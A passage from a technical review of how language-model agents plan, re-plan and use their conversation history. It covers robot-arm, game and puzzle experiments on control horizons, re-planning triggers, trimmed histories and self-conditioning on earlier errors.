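| After a failure or k actions | 2 | 64% | 66% | 40% |
| After a failure or k/2 actions | 4 | 72% | 66% | 50% |
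| After a failure or two actions | k | 73% | 71% | 55% |

In all 12 combinations, all the objects ended up in place more often when the model had one chance to re-plan, which in practice came after a failure. The average gain was 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the 12 gains were statistically significant.

Re-planning did not clearly improve the logic of the plans. A placement that would cause a collision fails and triggers a new call to the model, but putting a box in the basket too early causes no failure, so the robot carries on. When GPT-4.1 mini sorted fruit and groceries, re-planning raised the share of runs with every object in place from 69% to 96%, but the share that also followed all the rules rose only from 8% to 9%.

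A general weakness of re-planning only after failures is that legal but useless moves don't trigger a new plan. In a maze, for example, a wrong turn is usually a legal move. The experiment that let models resume a broken 8-puzzle plan from the last valid board had the same limit.

Among the three planners that could re-plan, the one with the shortest horizon had the highest task completion in 10 of the 12 combinations. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a shorter horizon does not meaningfully improve performance.

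That conclusion is probably too strong. With 50 runs per planner and success rates near 50%, a gap has to be roughly 20 percentage points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real difference. If the three horizons were equally good and the 12 comparisons were independent, the probability of the shortest horizon coming first in at least 10 of them would be less than one in a thousand. The comparisons share models and tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to explain by chance.

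The difference could also come from the number of model calls rather than the horizon. The planner with the longest horizon could re-plan only once, so a second failed placement ended its run, while the planner with the shortest horizon could recover many times. Testing a planner that re-plans only after failures, with no limit on how often, would separate the two explanations.

### How re-planning can break a correct plan

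Re-planning can repair a faulty plan, but it can also spoil a good one. GPT-4.1 mini's first plans for packing groceries followed the order rules in all 50 arrangements. When it re-planned halfway through the task, only 82% of the final plans followed them, compared with 92% when it re-planned every two actions.

Re-planning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's performance much more in the task with the cubes. Its first plans put every cube in the basket in 86% of runs. When it re-planned every two actions, the share fell to 33%, although it followed the order rules slightly more often. Both planners started from the same plans, so re-planning must have replaced many placements that would have worked.

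The opposite happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash made a fruit salad. Its first plans followed the rules in 32% of runs, compared with 74% when it re-planned every two actions.

A simple model shows why the effect can go either way. Suppose each re-plan breaks a correct plan with probability b and repairs an incorrect one with probability g. If xₙ is the chance that the plan is correct after n re-plans, then

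xₙ₊₁ = (1 − b)xₙ + g(1 − xₙ).

If each re-plan breaks a correct plan with probability b and fixes an incorrect one with probability g, the share of correct plans approaches g / (g + b) after many re-plans, whatever the quality of the first plan. With b = 0.05 and g = 0.20, the limit is 80%. After four re-plans, a model whose first plans are correct 50% of the time would rise to about 70%, and one that starts at 90% would fall to about 83%.

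Frequent re-planning therefore helps when the first plan is worse than this limit and hurts when the plan is better. The calculation leaves out the actions the robot has already taken. If the robot has put a box in the basket too early, a new plan can't always fix that.

Showing the model its old plan makes it less likely to break a correct one, but also less likely to repair an incorrect one. Another option is to re-plan only when there is reason to doubt the current plan, which requires a way to detect when that is the case.

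### Renewing a written plan at fixed intervals

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) called the model before every action, so the control horizon was always 1. They instead varied how often the model wrote a new plan in words before choosing its action. At the other steps, the model was given its latest plan and produced only an action.

Llama 3.3 70B, without extra training, played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and a game of finding a route through a network that the player can only partly see. In both games, the model scored highest when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In Crafter, it earned 34.3% of the maximum reward when it never wrote a plan, 37.9% when it wrote one every four steps, and 34.9% when it wrote one at every step. Planning at every step also took 38,836 output tokens per game, more than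 three times as many as planning every four steps.

In the network game, the model that planned at every step backtracked to the place it had just left more often than any other model. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that constant planning made it keep switching plans. An accumulation of old plans is an unlikely cause, because the prompt kept only the latest plan. Models that never planned also backtracked often, so a plan seems to help mainly by keeping the model on one course for several steps.

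The best re-planning frequency depended on the model and the game. In the network game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or with a single plan made at the start. In Crafter, Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse as it planned more often. Both results fit the idea that a new plan helps only if it is likely to be better than what the model would do without it.

These results suggest that stepwise prompting can work less well when the model reconsiders its whole strategy at each step, as ReAct allows it to do. A stepwise prompt can avoid this by having the model keep the same plan for several turns. The results don't show that five actions per call would work better than one, since the model saw the current state before every action.

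### Re-planning after a surprise

A model that re-plans on a fixed schedule may make a new plan when everything is going well, or wait several steps after something has gone wrong. If it re-plans only when an action fails, it will miss errors that don't stop an action. Another option is to re-plan when an observation contradicts an assumption behind the current plan.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A language model chose a task for one cook, such as chopping or washing up, and a simpler program carried it out. A separate program controlled the other cook and could change tasks without warning.

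The system used the partner's movements to estimate which task the partner was doing. If the partner did something very unlikely for that task, the system interrupted its own cook and asked the language model for a new task. It did so only if its estimate had been stable and confident, and if it had not interrupted the cook recently.

The table shows results with GPT-4o in an open kitchen, where the partners preferred plating and washing up. The model received the same information about the partner in all four versions.

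| When the system interrupts the current task | Average reward | Re-plans per game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner does something unexpected | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| The partner finishes a task or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| Another language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

Rewards varied by several hundred points from game to game, so these are effectively equal. Re-planning after surprises had the highest average reward in only three of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. It was clearly more efficient, averaging fewer than ten re-plans per game in every combination. In the open kitchen, a version that never interrupted a task because of a surprise averaged 1,190 points, so a few well-timed re-plans may have helped.

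Unlike the mazes and the robot tasks, this game can change while the model is following its plan. In a deterministic puzzle, nothing unexpected happens unless the model has made an error. An equivalent trigger for such a puzzle would be to have the model predict the state after each move, and to call the model again when the actual state differs. This would catch errors in tracking the state, but not a bad move whose result the model predicted correctly.

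A system can also limit how often a trigger takes effect. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a robot controller that waits a minimum number of steps between calls and keeps each new plan for a minimum number of steps. It can override both limits after repeated failures.

On a real robot arm that had to pick up fruit, a single plan succeeded in 8% of attempts. Re-planning without BRACE's limits succeeded in 24%, with 3.4 re-plans per attempt, and BRACE succeeded in 40%, with 1.9. BRACE also shortened the prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to less frequent re-planning alone. In one simulated navigation test, re-planning about 4.5 times per run did not improve the success rate, which was 53.3% with and without it.

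### Training a model to decide when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first asked models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned either at every step or not at all. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. It first learned from 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had written new plans every 2 to 12 steps. It then played the game itself and was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

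| Model in Crafter | When it plans | Share of maximum reward | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | Never | 29.8% | 878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | When it chooses | 38.7% | 1,714 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 27.4% | 505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 21.0% | 10,819 |

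The trained 8B model slightly outscored the 70B model with 85% fewer output tokens, but only the 8B model had been trained on the game, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of planning. In a fairer comparison, it beat an 8B model trained on the same moves without plans by almost nine percentage points. When the planning model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without examples of when to plan, it did worse than the model that never planned.

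The experiment did not include an 8B model that went through both stages and then planned at a fixed interval, so it shows that learning to use plans helped, but not that the learned timing was better than planning every four steps. GPT-5 mini classified 41% of the plans in the fully trained model's games as justified responses to changed circumstances, up from 35% before reinforcement learning, which is modest evidence that the timing itself improved.

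Work outside language models supports the general idea. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a program to choose between a fast reaction and a slow search, partly according to how uncertain the fast system was. The program reached its goals sooner than programs that always reacted or always searched.

Newer systems learn when to consider other plans or how many actions to take per turn. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) predicts the results of its plans as images before it acts. After training on box puzzles with a reward only for success, it began to check one plan's predicted outcome and explore alternatives only when needed. It re-plans within a response, before any move, so it can't correct a wrong prediction. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a 4B model that learned to take about two actions per turn while using software tools. The model had the highest success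 rate in its comparison and averaged 3.74 turns per task.

### Putting the checks inside the plan

A plan can also respond to events without another call to the model if the model writes a short program instead of a list of actions. The program might, for example, have the robot approach a bowl, check whether the approach worked, and try again if it did not. Only the results that the program requests go back to the model.

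In October 2026, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, on 700 simulated tasks. In one version, the model controlled the robot with programs. In the other, it called one robot function at a time and received images after every movement. Both versions used the same robot functions. The model succeeded on 71.7% of tasks with programs and 63.1% with single calls. It completed 96 tasks only with programs and 36 only with single calls.

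This is the best evidence so far that a current model can gain from doing more in each turn. But the programs could check the robot's state and change course, so they weren't fixed plans. They also let the model calculate positions exactly and store results for later. The gain could come from any of these abilities, so the result doesn't show that a plain list of several actions would beat one action at a time.

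Both versions were limited to 40 calls on most tasks and 100 on the longest ones. Since one program can contain many actions, the version with programs could take more actions within the same limit. On the tasks that both versions solved, programs reduced the average number of calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the input from 788,000 tokens to 276,000.

### Tokens, money and time

Longer control horizons reduce the number of tokens faster than the number of calls, because a model normally processes the whole history again on every turn. The table extends the earlier example of a 50-action task to longer control horizons. The first prompt has 500 tokens, and each turn adds 100 more.

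| Actions per turn | Turns | Input tokens | Equivalent full-price tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 147,500 | 19,610 |
| 2 | 25 | 42,500 | 6,860 |
| 5 | 10 | 9,500 | 2,210 |
| 10 | 5 | 3,500 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Going from one action per turn to five cuts the number of turns by a factor of 5 and the total input by a factor of more than 15. The input figure assumes that each turn adds 100 tokens, however many actions it contains. If the history records a new state after every action, a five-action turn adds 500 tokens, and the total input over ten turns is 27,500 tokens.

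Agents often take enough turns for this to matter. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports averages of 12 to 62 turns per task for most combinations of model and workload. With the prompt sizes above, 12 turns would require 12,600 input tokens, and 62 turns 220,100.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of this repetition. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. In the last column of the table, stored tokens are priced at a tenth of the normal rate. With that discount, one action per turn costs about nine times as much as five actions per turn, instead of more than 15 times.

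Caching works well when each turn adds text to the end of the history. If the program instead replaces the old grid near the top of the prompt, everything from that point on is uncached and costs the full price. Caching also doesn't shorten the history the model has to use, so it can't prevent errors caused by a long context. It doesn't make the model's own reasoning cheaper either. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn produces 50,000 tokens over 50 turns and 10,000 over ten.

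In the robot experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the version that wrote programs used 65% fewer input tokens than the single-call version on the tasks that both solved, but its average cost was only 55% lower, at $0.74 compared with $1.63. Si and colleagues attribute the difference partly to caching, which lowered the price of resending the single-call version's long histories.

When a robot has to react, the delay from re-planning can matter more than the monetary cost. Liu and colleagues measured how long one re-planning call took in simulated navigation as more robots added messages to the prompt. The call took 2.3 seconds with one robot and a 2,847-token prompt, and almost 30 seconds with eight robots and a 38,924-token prompt. A trained filter that removed about three-quarters of the larger prompt cut the delay to 11 seconds, with almost no change in the success rate. Removing the same amount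 at random lowered the success rate from 80% to 65%.

A simulated puzzle doesn't change while the model plans, so a score can fail to reflect the time and compute used at all. A fair comparison would give each format the same total compute, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. With whole-plan prompting, the model could use that compute for longer reasoning or for several complete plans. If a program can test the plans in a simulator, only one has to work. A model with an independent 10% chance of writing a correct plan on each attempt would produce at least one in 20 attempts 88% of the time.

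The experiments above rarely make this comparison. Wang and colleagues' robot planners had more calls at shorter horizons. Si and colleagues equalised calls but not tokens or actions, though they used their recorded runs to calculate what would have happened under different token limits. On one group of tasks, programs needed 564,000 tokens per task to match the final success rate of single calls, which used 3.18 million. The model was not told about these limits during the runs, and might have worked differently if it had been.

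## Experiments that change what the model remembers

Models often do worse as the history in a stepwise prompt grows. The cause could be the length of the context, the mistakes in it, or the lack of something the model needs, such as a list of the places it has already visited. Researchers can test these explanations by editing the history in the prompt while leaving the task unchanged.

### A running total

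In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total, and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Because the model is given both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any mistake is in carrying out the plan.

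Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the compounding formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn.

However, accuracy fell as the run went on, even though an old error did not count again on later turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

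When the models had no running total to keep, they were almost perfect throughout at both looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, so the difficulty lay mainly in state tracking.

In this task, the program never shows the model the correct total, whereas a stepwise puzzle shows the updated board after every move. The task is more like producing a whole plan over many turns. It can show how a history affects a model, but not how much feedback would help.

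### False histories

To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are right, any decline since the first turn must come from the longer context. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes, because the length is the same. They call the effect of the mistakes self-conditioning.

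They found both effects. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But greater size did not remove self-conditioning, as these models also became less accurate when the share of errors rose, possibly because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

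Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld's household chores resembled it, as did 33% in the online shop WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. This is much weaker evidence than the false histories, because a model that misunderstands a task may repeat a mistake whether or not the earlier one is in its context. The loops in the stepwise Tower of Hanoi test could also come from either self-conditioning or misunderstanding.

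### Reminders and distractions

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined which parts of a long task fail first. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and recognise any code it had already seen. With an ordinary history, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but late in the run it got worse at recognising old codes.

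Serval then added 10 to one count in the model's history, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message included the true count, however, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. When a model solves a puzzle step by step, the redrawn board similarly reminds it of its position.

Error-free text could also harm performance. When a block of irrelevant prose came before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it added the two numbers about as accurately as before. Giving the model a list of the codes already seen roughly halved its error rate in recognising them, but also made it lose count in all 20 runs.

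In a further test with the irrelevant prose, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in no runs with one. Serval tested only small and medium-sized Qwen3 models without reasoning, so stronger models may be harder to distract.

### What reasoning changed

When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

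They suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Second, the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned about each turn from scratch, without referring to its earlier answers.

Ordinary chain-of-thought was less effective. Errors in the history still made the Gemma 3 models less accurate, even when they reasoned step by step as requested. The models also stopped writing out their reasoning if the history contained only short answers, so the experimenters had to keep the earlier reasoning in the prompt and use a program to insert errors into it. That makes this test less clean than the one with reasoning models.

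Asking models to check their earlier totals did not solve the problem either. The checks helped the Gemma models at first, but then filled their context and made them fail sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate total for longer when its prompt contained fewer past turns. The old turns can be deleted because the latest total summarises them. The current board does the same in a fully visible puzzle, which is why MAKER could solve the Tower of Hanoi with almost no history.

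### How many steps fit in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps completed in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 or fewer |

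GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps under the compounding formula, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. Long reasoning seems to have made this possible. Gemma 3 12B improved little when it instead used a similar number of tokens to generate many short answers and vote among them.

These figures show that some reasoning models of 2025 could carry out a long plan in a single response, but they don't apply directly to puzzles. Numbers can be added in any order or in groups, whereas each move in a puzzle depends on the position left by the last one. In a second test, models had to multiply a chain of small matrices, where the order matters. Without reasoning, they couldn't multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again let them handle considerably longer chains.

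In one of the study's appendices, Sinha and colleagues come close to comparing the two formats directly. They kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. No single number per turn was best. Qwen3 32B did worse, and used more tokens, when the additions were spread over many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with either very few or very many additions per turn, and badly in between.

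In this task, an extra turn lengthens the history but gives no new information about the state. The results therefore show the downside of taking more turns without the benefit they would have in a puzzle, and even that downside depended on the model.

### Keeping the old plan

Deleting the history doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues also ran their robot-arm planners without warm-starting, using a prompt that left out the old plan and the record of which actions had succeeded or failed. They made 24 comparisons across four tasks, three models and two control horizons.

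Warm-starting the planner with the old plan raised the task completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 28.2 percentage points. Thirteen of these increases were statistically significant, and none of the three decreases was. In several cases, the planner almost never completed the task without the old plan.

Having the old plan in the prompt made models less likely to change it. In 21 of 24 comparisons, warm-started models introduced fewer new violations of the rules about order and sorting, by an average of 7 percentage points. But in 16 of the 24, they were less likely to repair existing violations. Six of those 16 results were statistically significant.

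The re-planning model from the previous section shows why this trade can be worthwhile. Suppose that removing the old plan raises the chance of breaking a correct plan from 5% to 12%, and the chance of repairing an incorrect one from 20% to 25%. The share of correct plans then approaches 68% instead of 80%, even though the language model repairs incorrect plans more often. The chance of repair would have to reach 48% to keep the share at 80%.

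*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found a similar tendency in conversations. It used GPT-4o to rate how closely models' final answers followed their previous ones, and models kept to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right. An old plan should therefore help most when it is already mostly correct.

The robot experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the plan, because the shorter prompt also left out the record of failures. Without that record, a model may propose the same failed placement again, especially at a temperature of zero, which Wang and colleagues used. Testing the plan and the record in separate prompts would show how much each contributed.

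The record of failures may also explain why an old plan can help a model even though old answers can hurt it. In the running-sum test, wrong totals appeared in the history like any other answer. The robot's prompt marked failed actions as failures, which gave the model evidence that it should try something else. Violations of the order rules were not marked as mistakes, and warm-started models repaired them less often.

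### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A widely cited experiment on conversations can seem to favour asking for everything at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

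Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several messages than when it was given complete. Splitting up the wording did little harm, since models that received all the pieces in one message performed 95% as well as with the complete instruction. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much as the others.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts at a given task were only 16% worse than when they had complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models often guessed missing details, answered too early and kept relying on those answers after the user supplied the facts. Their long replies may have made this worse by adding assumptions that the models later confused with the user's requirements.

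Laban and Hayashi tried two repairs on four of the tasks, with the results below.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a final message | 76.6% | 66.5% |

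The second and last rows are the most useful comparison for planning. In both, the last message before the final answer contains all the information, but in the last row the earlier conversation also remains in the context. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that conversation than without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. A complete and correct message therefore did not cancel out the effect of the earlier turns.

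In other respects, the experiment differs considerably from planning in a visible puzzle. A maze prompt contains the whole task from the start, so the model can make a good first move without guessing at missing facts, and later turns show the results of its own moves. The simulated conversations are more like tasks in which the model has to discover facts as it goes. In those tasks, though, an agent usually chooses what to look for, whereas the simulated user decided which piece to reveal next.

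Researchers also disagree about the cause of the loss. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method based on this idea greatly reduced the loss. If they are right, the 39% figure is even less relevant to puzzles with fixed rules and an explicit goal.

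### Removing the model's own replies

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) repeated the conversation test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instructions arrived in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3 14B).

They then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This increase recovered only about a seventh of the average loss, so the models' own replies were not the main cause of the loss overall.

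Although the average effect was small, some tasks had large gains and others had large losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft can be useful. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, because repeated runs of the same edited conversation did not always give the same result.

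The shorter length of the replacements did not explain the rise in scores. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with chatbots. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, the answers were often as good as those given with the full history, or better, as judged by GPT-5. The test included GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models. In 14% of turns, GPT-5.2's answer contained something wrongly carried over from an earlier reply, such as a setting from old code. So reasoning doesn't protect models from every misleading history, even though it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum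 task.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 of the carried-over errors they tested disappeared. This result is less striking than it sounds because a model can't copy a setting that is no longer in its context, and some of the errors might have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

### Trimmed histories in games

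*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on games. It compared four kinds of history in eight interactive tests, including a maze, the number puzzle 2048, ALFWorld and WebShop. With the first kind, the model saw its full history. With the second, it saw only the last six turns. With the third, the history grew to 12 turns, and the program then deleted all but the latest turn. The fourth did the same but kept a written summary of the deleted turns.

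| Model and test | Full history | Last six turns | Cleared at 12 turns | Cleared, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, maze | 39.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, average of all eight | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maze | 48.0 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of all eight | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, maze | 62.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, average of all eight | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

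On average, all three models did worst with the full history, and the harm was greatest in the maze. These models answered without a reasoning mode, so the result fits the earlier finding that such models are sensitive to their own past answers. Wan and colleagues tuned the length of the shorter histories for the best scores, which favours trimming somewhat but is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the maze.

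They attribute the effect to imitation. A language model's attention weights show which parts of the context influence each new word. As the history grew, the weight on the model's own earlier replies increased, while the weight on the game's messages stayed about the same. The model gave particular weight to the position in its earlier replies that matched the one it was writing, as if copying a template. Clearing the history reduced this pattern by 7%. These measurements don't prove that imitation caused the lower scores, but they suggest a way to test the idea.

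Wan and colleagues trained the models to prefer the action they had chosen with a short history over the one they had chosen with a long history, without using any reward from the games. After training, Qwen3 8B's average rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with the cleared one. Clearing the history still raised the average more than training did.

The summaries gave little benefit beyond clearing the history. In a separate web-research task, a summary could even make the model overconfident. When the program deleted every past turn and kept only a summary, the model answered early in 64% of cases, and those answers averaged 37 points out of 100. With no summary, it answered early in 29% of cases, and those answers averaged 56 points. Its total score was still slightly higher with the summary because it answered many more questions. Keeping six recent turns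 beside the summary removed most of the overconfidence.

### What a short history has to keep

Trimming doesn't always help. In ALFWorld and WebShop, GPT-4o mini did best with its full history, scoring 62.0 in ALFWorld compared with at most 56.2 for the trimmed versions. Wan and colleagues describe failures in which the program had deleted an early fact that the model needed later. In ALFWorld, for example, the model has to remember which containers it has opened, because the current view doesn't show this.

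*RLiD* (2026) shows that a small addition can make up for a short history. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld, received only the last two steps. In most of the failed runs the researchers inspected, it kept returning to the same three or four containers until it reached the 50-step limit, without opening other cupboards. When the program added a list of visited and unvisited places, the success rate after 40 rounds of training rose from 52.2% to 79.9%. The gap had narrowed by the end of training, when the model succeeded 91.8% of the time without the list and 97.8% with it.

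That list contains the same information as a full history but makes loops obvious. The raw history in ING-VP may not have stopped its models from repeating themselves because they still had to compare many past grids to detect a repeat.

A program can also learn what to keep. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a short record that a small Python program updates after every step. If sₜ is the record at step t, the program calculates

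sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the last action. A language model proposed many versions of the program φ, and a search kept those that preserved the agent's success rate with less text. The agent itself did not change.

The resulting records reduced the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Success rates were 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3), so the shorter input had no clear effect on performance. Unlike the small models in the maze, this agent did not perform measurably worse with the full history.

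The best form of memory also depends on what the model needs to remember. *S3Gym* (2026) tested memory carried from one game to the next in seven text games, including chess, Minesweeper and Snake. Summaries helped when a model could reduce its experience to general rules, but the raw history was often better when success depended on the details of particular positions. Within a single puzzle, the exact position matters on every move, so a summary that describes it imprecisely can do more harm than a short record that contains only the position.

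## Tasks where the model must act to learn what it needs

A maze prompt contains every fact that a perfect reasoner needs to write the whole plan. In other tasks, the model can learn some facts only by acting. A household robot has to open a cupboard to find out whether the cup is inside, and a player of an unfamiliar game has to press a button to learn what it does. A plan written entirely in advance can fail in these tasks however well the model reasons, because the right later actions depend on facts that aren't in the prompt.

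### When a fixed plan can't work

Suppose a player has to find a secret number from 1 to 1,000 and may ask only "Is it above x?" for any x. If the player hears each answer before choosing the next question, they can halve the range every time. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Suppose a player must find a number from 1 to 1,000 by asking questions of the form "Is it above N?" A player who has to write down all the questions in advance needs 999. The numbers 500 and 501 get the same answer to every question except "Is it above 500?", so the list must include that question. The same argument applies to each of the other 998 pairs of neighbours. Ten questions fixed in advance would divide the range into only 11 groups, which gives the player at most a 1.1% chance of naming the right number.

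The difference disappears if the player may ask about binary digits instead. The number 1,000 has ten digits in binary, so the player can ask whether the first digit is a 1, then the second, and so on. The answers don't change which question is best to ask next, so ten questions are enough even if the player chooses them all beforehand. Feedback therefore helps only when the best next action depends on it, which isn't true of every task with hidden information.

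A player can also ask "Is it above x?" questions in batches, choosing each batch after hearing the answers to the previous one. This corresponds to a control horizon of several actions.

| Batches | Questions needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

A model that asks its questions in two batches can use the first 31 to split the range into 32 groups of at most 32 numbers, and another 31 to find the number within the right group. Seeing the answers once, between the batches, cuts the number of questions by 94% compared with asking them all in one batch, so a task can require feedback but not after every action.

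Extra actions can sometimes replace feedback. A robot looking for a cup in four cupboards could follow a fixed list of actions, opening each cupboard and trying to take a cup from it, if failed attempts do no harm. This approach stops working if the robot has too few moves to try every cupboard, or if a wrong action has lasting effects, as with a lock that jams after three wrong codes.

### Guessing games and hidden rules

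The game of 20 questions tests this kind of search. In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) had language models try to identify a hidden object or celebrity by questioning GPT-3.5, which answered incorrectly about 3% of the time. GPT-4 performed best, identifying 31% of the objects and 50% of the celebrities within 20 turns.

In its good games, GPT-4 began with questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half, as in the search for a number. For example, it asked whether the object was alive or fitted in one hand. Weaker models named specific things too early, contradicted earlier answers or repeated themselves. In one game, Vicuna 7B, a small open model, learned that the answer was an object and then asked whether it was a material object and whether it was a solid object.

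To test asking and guessing separately, the researchers had one model ask the questions and another make the final guess. On a metric that rewards both success and speed, GPT-4 scored 0.26 on objects when it did both jobs, and Vicuna 7B scored 0.07. GPT-4 scored only 0.08 when it guessed after Vicuna's questions, so good reasoning couldn't make up for uninformative questions. Vicuna scored 0.10 after GPT-4's questions, which suggests that it also made poor use of good information.

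*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on five games, three of which require the model to find hidden information.

| Game | Hidden information | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Word Guess | One of 40 five-letter words | Make up to 40 guesses and learn after each which letters are right |
| Movie Recommendation | How much a simulated user values each attribute of a film | Ask ten questions of the form "Would you prefer A over B?", then recommend a film |
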